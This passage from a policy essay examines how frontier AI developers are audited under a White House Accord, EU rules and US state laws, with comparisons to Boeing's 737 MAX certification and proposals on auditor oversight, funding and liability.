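The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. This order makes some sense, because hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit, and an auditor hired early can see how the company worked before it had standards. But the auditor will have to agree on a scope and probably a fee before anyone knows how much there is to test. A company in a hurry may also ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own advice. ISO 42006 prohibits certification bodies from doing this, but the Accord has no such rule.

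The standards are also internal, so six companies can write six different sets. The Accord gives the auditors no deadline, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results or show them to the government.

### Who may be an auditor

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's reading of the text is correct, though she runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms.

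Several groups want to do the audits. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety evaluators too close to the leading developers. It also reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR, which investigated the attack, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

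The alternatives also have problems. Defence contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients but may know less about how frontier developers train models. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another, which would give each reviewer a reason to find fault with a rival and perhaps a chance to learn its secrets. The accountants' association AICPA and the insurance start-up AIUC now sell a SOC 2 examination together with quarterly AIUC-1 tests of AI agents. This package combines two kinds of expertise but was designed more for business software than for models that might help someone make a weapon.

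Under the Accord, a company could hire any of these. Two weeks after signing, Anthropic was in early talks to add Hugging Face to its existing evaluators.

### The EU's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show another way that they comply with the law.

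The Code asks developers to have such a model evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it looked early for evaluators and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

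The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could exploit it by setting terms that suitable evaluators would refuse. For example, it could offer two weeks of access under a strict confidentiality agreement, then truthfully report that every serious candidate had declined. The EU's AI Office can ask about this because it receives the developer's safety report, including any reports from outside evaluators. Since August 2026 it has also had the power to fine developers and to evaluate models itself.

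Conformity assessment, the AI Act's other kind of check, applies to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Most providers of systems for the listed uses, including hiring software, may assess themselves. Some biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by a notified body, a private firm that a national government has approved. The provider picks and pays the firm. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The assessment covers particular uses, so these duties will not make audits of frontier models compulsory.

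### California drops the audit and keeps the disclosure

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of frontier models undergo third-party audits and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because, according to Lawfare, he thought it would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and was poorly suited to the pace of the technology.

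Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) are based on "trust but verify". The law that followed in September 2025, SB 53, relies more on trust than on verification. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a model, report how far they involved third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. An early version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

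ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification the state will catch only fairly egregious violations. It quotes the experts' warning that transparency alone is insufficient, since tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. FPF's *California’s SB 53* adds that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

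Supporters see the law's modesty as a strength. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and that its heavier duties fall on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see it as a way to gather evidence for later laws, though they also want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators. (By the time their report came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.)

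California has also considered giving private verifiers an official role. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve independent organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes similar bodies under the name "independent verification organisations". According to CIO Dive, California is building a framework to help businesses find third-party assessors, which one researcher called a first step toward "more required or expected audits". A directory would help businesses that want a rigorous audit, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient assessor listed.

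### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally required yearly independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 mostly follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could later help auditors, because it will at least know which developers have had incidents.

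Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices in SB 315 (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as part of a push by the states for a common framework in place of federal rules. A developer that already complies with California's law would have to add the audit.

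A mandate brings in companies that would never have invited an auditor. But New York City's bias audits were also compulsory, and employers still found ways to publish flattering numbers or avoid publishing any. The benefit of the Illinois law will depend largely on whether the state questions audits that look superficial.

### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and Trump opposes one. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" Congress's earlier plans.

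In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The proposed law would add a power to block training, which METR lacks at Anthropic. Amodei's critics can point out that Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so part of the law would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". But Anthropic would also have to obey an order to stop training, which is a large risk to accept just to burden competitors.

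### Boeing and the engineers who worked for two masters

The Accord's second layer is an internal team that checks the company's own controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly relied on Boeing staff when it certified the 737 MAX.

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer to run a unit of employees who check parts of a design against the safety rules and sign the required findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid the employees in its unit and made decisions about their careers. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45.

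For each part of the aircraft, Boeing submitted a certification plan, and the FAA decided whether to review the work itself or delegate it. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Delegating more is normal up to a point, as an agency learns which parts are routine, but difficulty arose when a part that had looked routine changed.

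That part was MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when the sensor indicated the nose was too high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

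In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report. This suggests that many of the people whose signatures the FAA relied on were afraid of the company that paid them. The survey doesn't establish that pressure caused the failure with MCAS. An engineer under no pressure could also have missed the danger, and the FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

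Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each member of the unit, and members may talk to the agency directly. Managers who interfere can be fined. The FAA must also review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certification of the most safety-critical features.

In 2024 an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's changes to the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who gets furloughed first.

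An AI developer's internal safety team has less protection than Boeing's engineers had even before the 2020 reform, because it answers to no regulator. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Accord's board committee could help if the team is allowed to speak to it without managers present, but the Accord doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's limits on which employees Apollo may talk to are close to the opposite of the 2020 reform.

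Delegation also has a defence. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all this work itself. Flying had also become much safer during decades of delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone the FAA could have hired, and the people who train frontier models probably know those models better than anyone a regulator could hire.

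### The regimes compared

Illinois apart, the rules for AI differ from aviation mostly in what happens before and after the audit.

| | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice | EU notified bodies | California and New York | US aircraft design since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The provider | The developer, if it wants one | The manufacturer proposes its own staff |
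| Who pays? | Not specified | Not specified, usually the developer | The provider | The developer's choice | The manufacturer |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | Nobody, but the Code lists qualifications | A national authority | Nobody | The FAA, person by person |
| Who sees the full report? | The board committee | The AI Office | The provider, and authorities on request | Whoever the developer chooses | The FAA |
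| Does anyone recheck the work? | No provision | The AI Office may test the model itself | The national authority monitors the body | No provision | The FAA reviews some of it |
| What can false information cost the company? | No stated penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | Civil fines and possible prosecution |

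The last row matters more than it may seem. Suppose an honest finding would delay a new model by 30 days, and each day is worth $10 million to the developer. Hiding the finding saves $300 million. California's highest fine is $1 million per violation, so a single lie would pay even if the state were certain to discover it. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in sales could owe $600 million, and lying would lose money on average once the chance of discovery passed 50%. (A scandal would also cost customers and bring lawsuits, so the fine is only part of the deterrent.)

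These penalties fall on developers. None of the AI regimes in the table sets a specific fine for an auditor that signs a false report on a frontier model, although a notified body can lose its approval. The auditor's reputation would also suffer, but that risk didn't stop BF Borgers from signing false audit reports.

### A body to oversee AI auditors

Several proposals would subject auditors to oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and colleagues also drew on audits in other industries and recommended a national board to accredit AI auditors and help them get access. Hadfield and Clark went further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy services from a licensed regulator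 of its choice.

Competition between private regulators could produce better methods than a government would write. It could also produce lenient regulators, like the lenient garages in New York's emissions tests, since developers would be the customers. The scheme therefore depends on a government that can tell when a private regulator is failing and is willing to revoke its licence, but this is hard when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

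An overseer of frontier auditors would have very few audits to look at, which changes how it should recheck them. Suppose there are 12 audits a year, each with 50 tests, and one auditor has invented the results of 10 tests. If the overseer repeats every test in 20% of the audits, it has a 20% chance of picking the false one. If it instead repeats a random 10 of the 50 tests in every audit, it does about the same amount of work. The chance that it includes at least one invented result is then

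1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × ... × 31/41) ≈ 0.92.

The overseer should check part of every audit. This works only for tests that someone can repeat, and the developer would have to keep the audited version of the model so that the overseer can use it.

### Who should pay

A pooled fund is the simplest way to keep a developer from controlling its assessor's fee. Each of the six signatories might pay in $5 million a year, and an independent board would assign assessors and pay them from the $30 million. A developer that disliked a report would still owe its share the next year. This copies the central payment in Gujarat. The developer could still refuse to admit a particular team, so the board would also need a say over access.

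After Enron, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies buy insurance against losses from false accounts, with the insurer choosing and paying the auditor. For AI, as with AIUC-1, this would work better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes that exceed the policy's limit.

### Liability

Courts could make developers and auditors more careful without a new inspectorate. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should pay for harm from unusually dangerous AI even if they were not negligent. He would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe too large for any court to compensate. Developers who expect to pay would have a reason to want auditors who find problems.

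Current law is much less clear. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This uncertainty may make developers cautious, but it leaves auditors with little idea of what a court would expect of them.

Liability protection can also make hollow audits more valuable. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages, and an official certificate would halve that. The certificate is worth $50 million to the developer even if the audit was poor. Lenient verifiers would have plenty of customers, and people harmed by the model would have a weaker case. A law like SB 813 would therefore need to withdraw the protection if the certificate turned out to be unfounded, and ideally let victims sue the verifier too.

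### Capture, cost and a shortage of auditors

The signatories of the Accord have agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards together. They will write standards they can satisfy. If Congress later turns these into law, as the Accord suggests it might, a newcomer with a different and perhaps safer method could have to copy the six largest companies before it may compete. Critics of the Illinois law similarly complained that it "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). An overseer with outside members would help, as would rules that state a result and leave the method open, but neither removes the problem, because much of the expertise is inside those six companies.

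Cost is a more manageable objection. Apollo's team of six will spend about 3,800 hours at OpenAI. At $300 an hour, an assessment of that size would cost $1.14 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue, it would be 23%. Thresholds like California's therefore protect small companies from this cost quite well, though they could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

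There are also too few auditors. METR has six people at Anthropic. Teams of that size at all six signatories would require 36 people, but METR had a total staff of about 30 in 2025. It is growing, but training takes time, and a December 31 deadline pushes the other signatories towards whoever is available. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related problem, that the systems are changing faster than the auditors' methods. A strict mandate introduced too early could fill the gap with firms that can write audit reports but can't test models. New York City's bias audits attracted some auditors of this sort.

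### False comfort

An empty audit can leave people worse off than no audit if it leads them to take more risks. A hospital that would have waited a year before letting an AI agent handle prescriptions might go ahead because the developer has an independent auditor. The Accord encourages such risk-taking by stating, before any auditor has reported, that its four layers "will give" the public confidence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether even Anthropic's arrangement, the most open so far, will create meaningful oversight.

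Defenders can answer that the alternative is the developer's unsupported word, and that outsiders have already learned things from METR's published criticisms that they could not have learned otherwise. This is a good argument for audits whose scope, redactions and refused requests are public, but a poor one for audits where the public learns only that a company has hired someone.

### Should governments test the models themselves?

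A government tester doesn't rely on AI companies for business. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which private auditors mostly can't see, and it can order a company to act if the law allows. Probably only a government tester could properly test for some risks, such as whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device.

The United States has moved partly in this direction. A June 2026 executive order calls for early government access to frontier models, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for an access period of up to 30 days. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing by the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. A developer that would lose $10 million a day by delaying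 a release might still choose to pay the minimum fine.

Governments have weaknesses as testers too. The FAA couldn't hire enough engineers to stop relying on Boeing's, and AI researchers cost more. Political leaders can pressure a government tester, as critics suspect happened at the PCAOB, or cut its budget. Testing a finished model also misses what happens inside the company before release, which embedded assessors can see more easily. A sensible division would give governments the weapons-related tests and the power to stop a release, and leave the daily work inside companies to assessors whom the government approves and occasionally rechecks.
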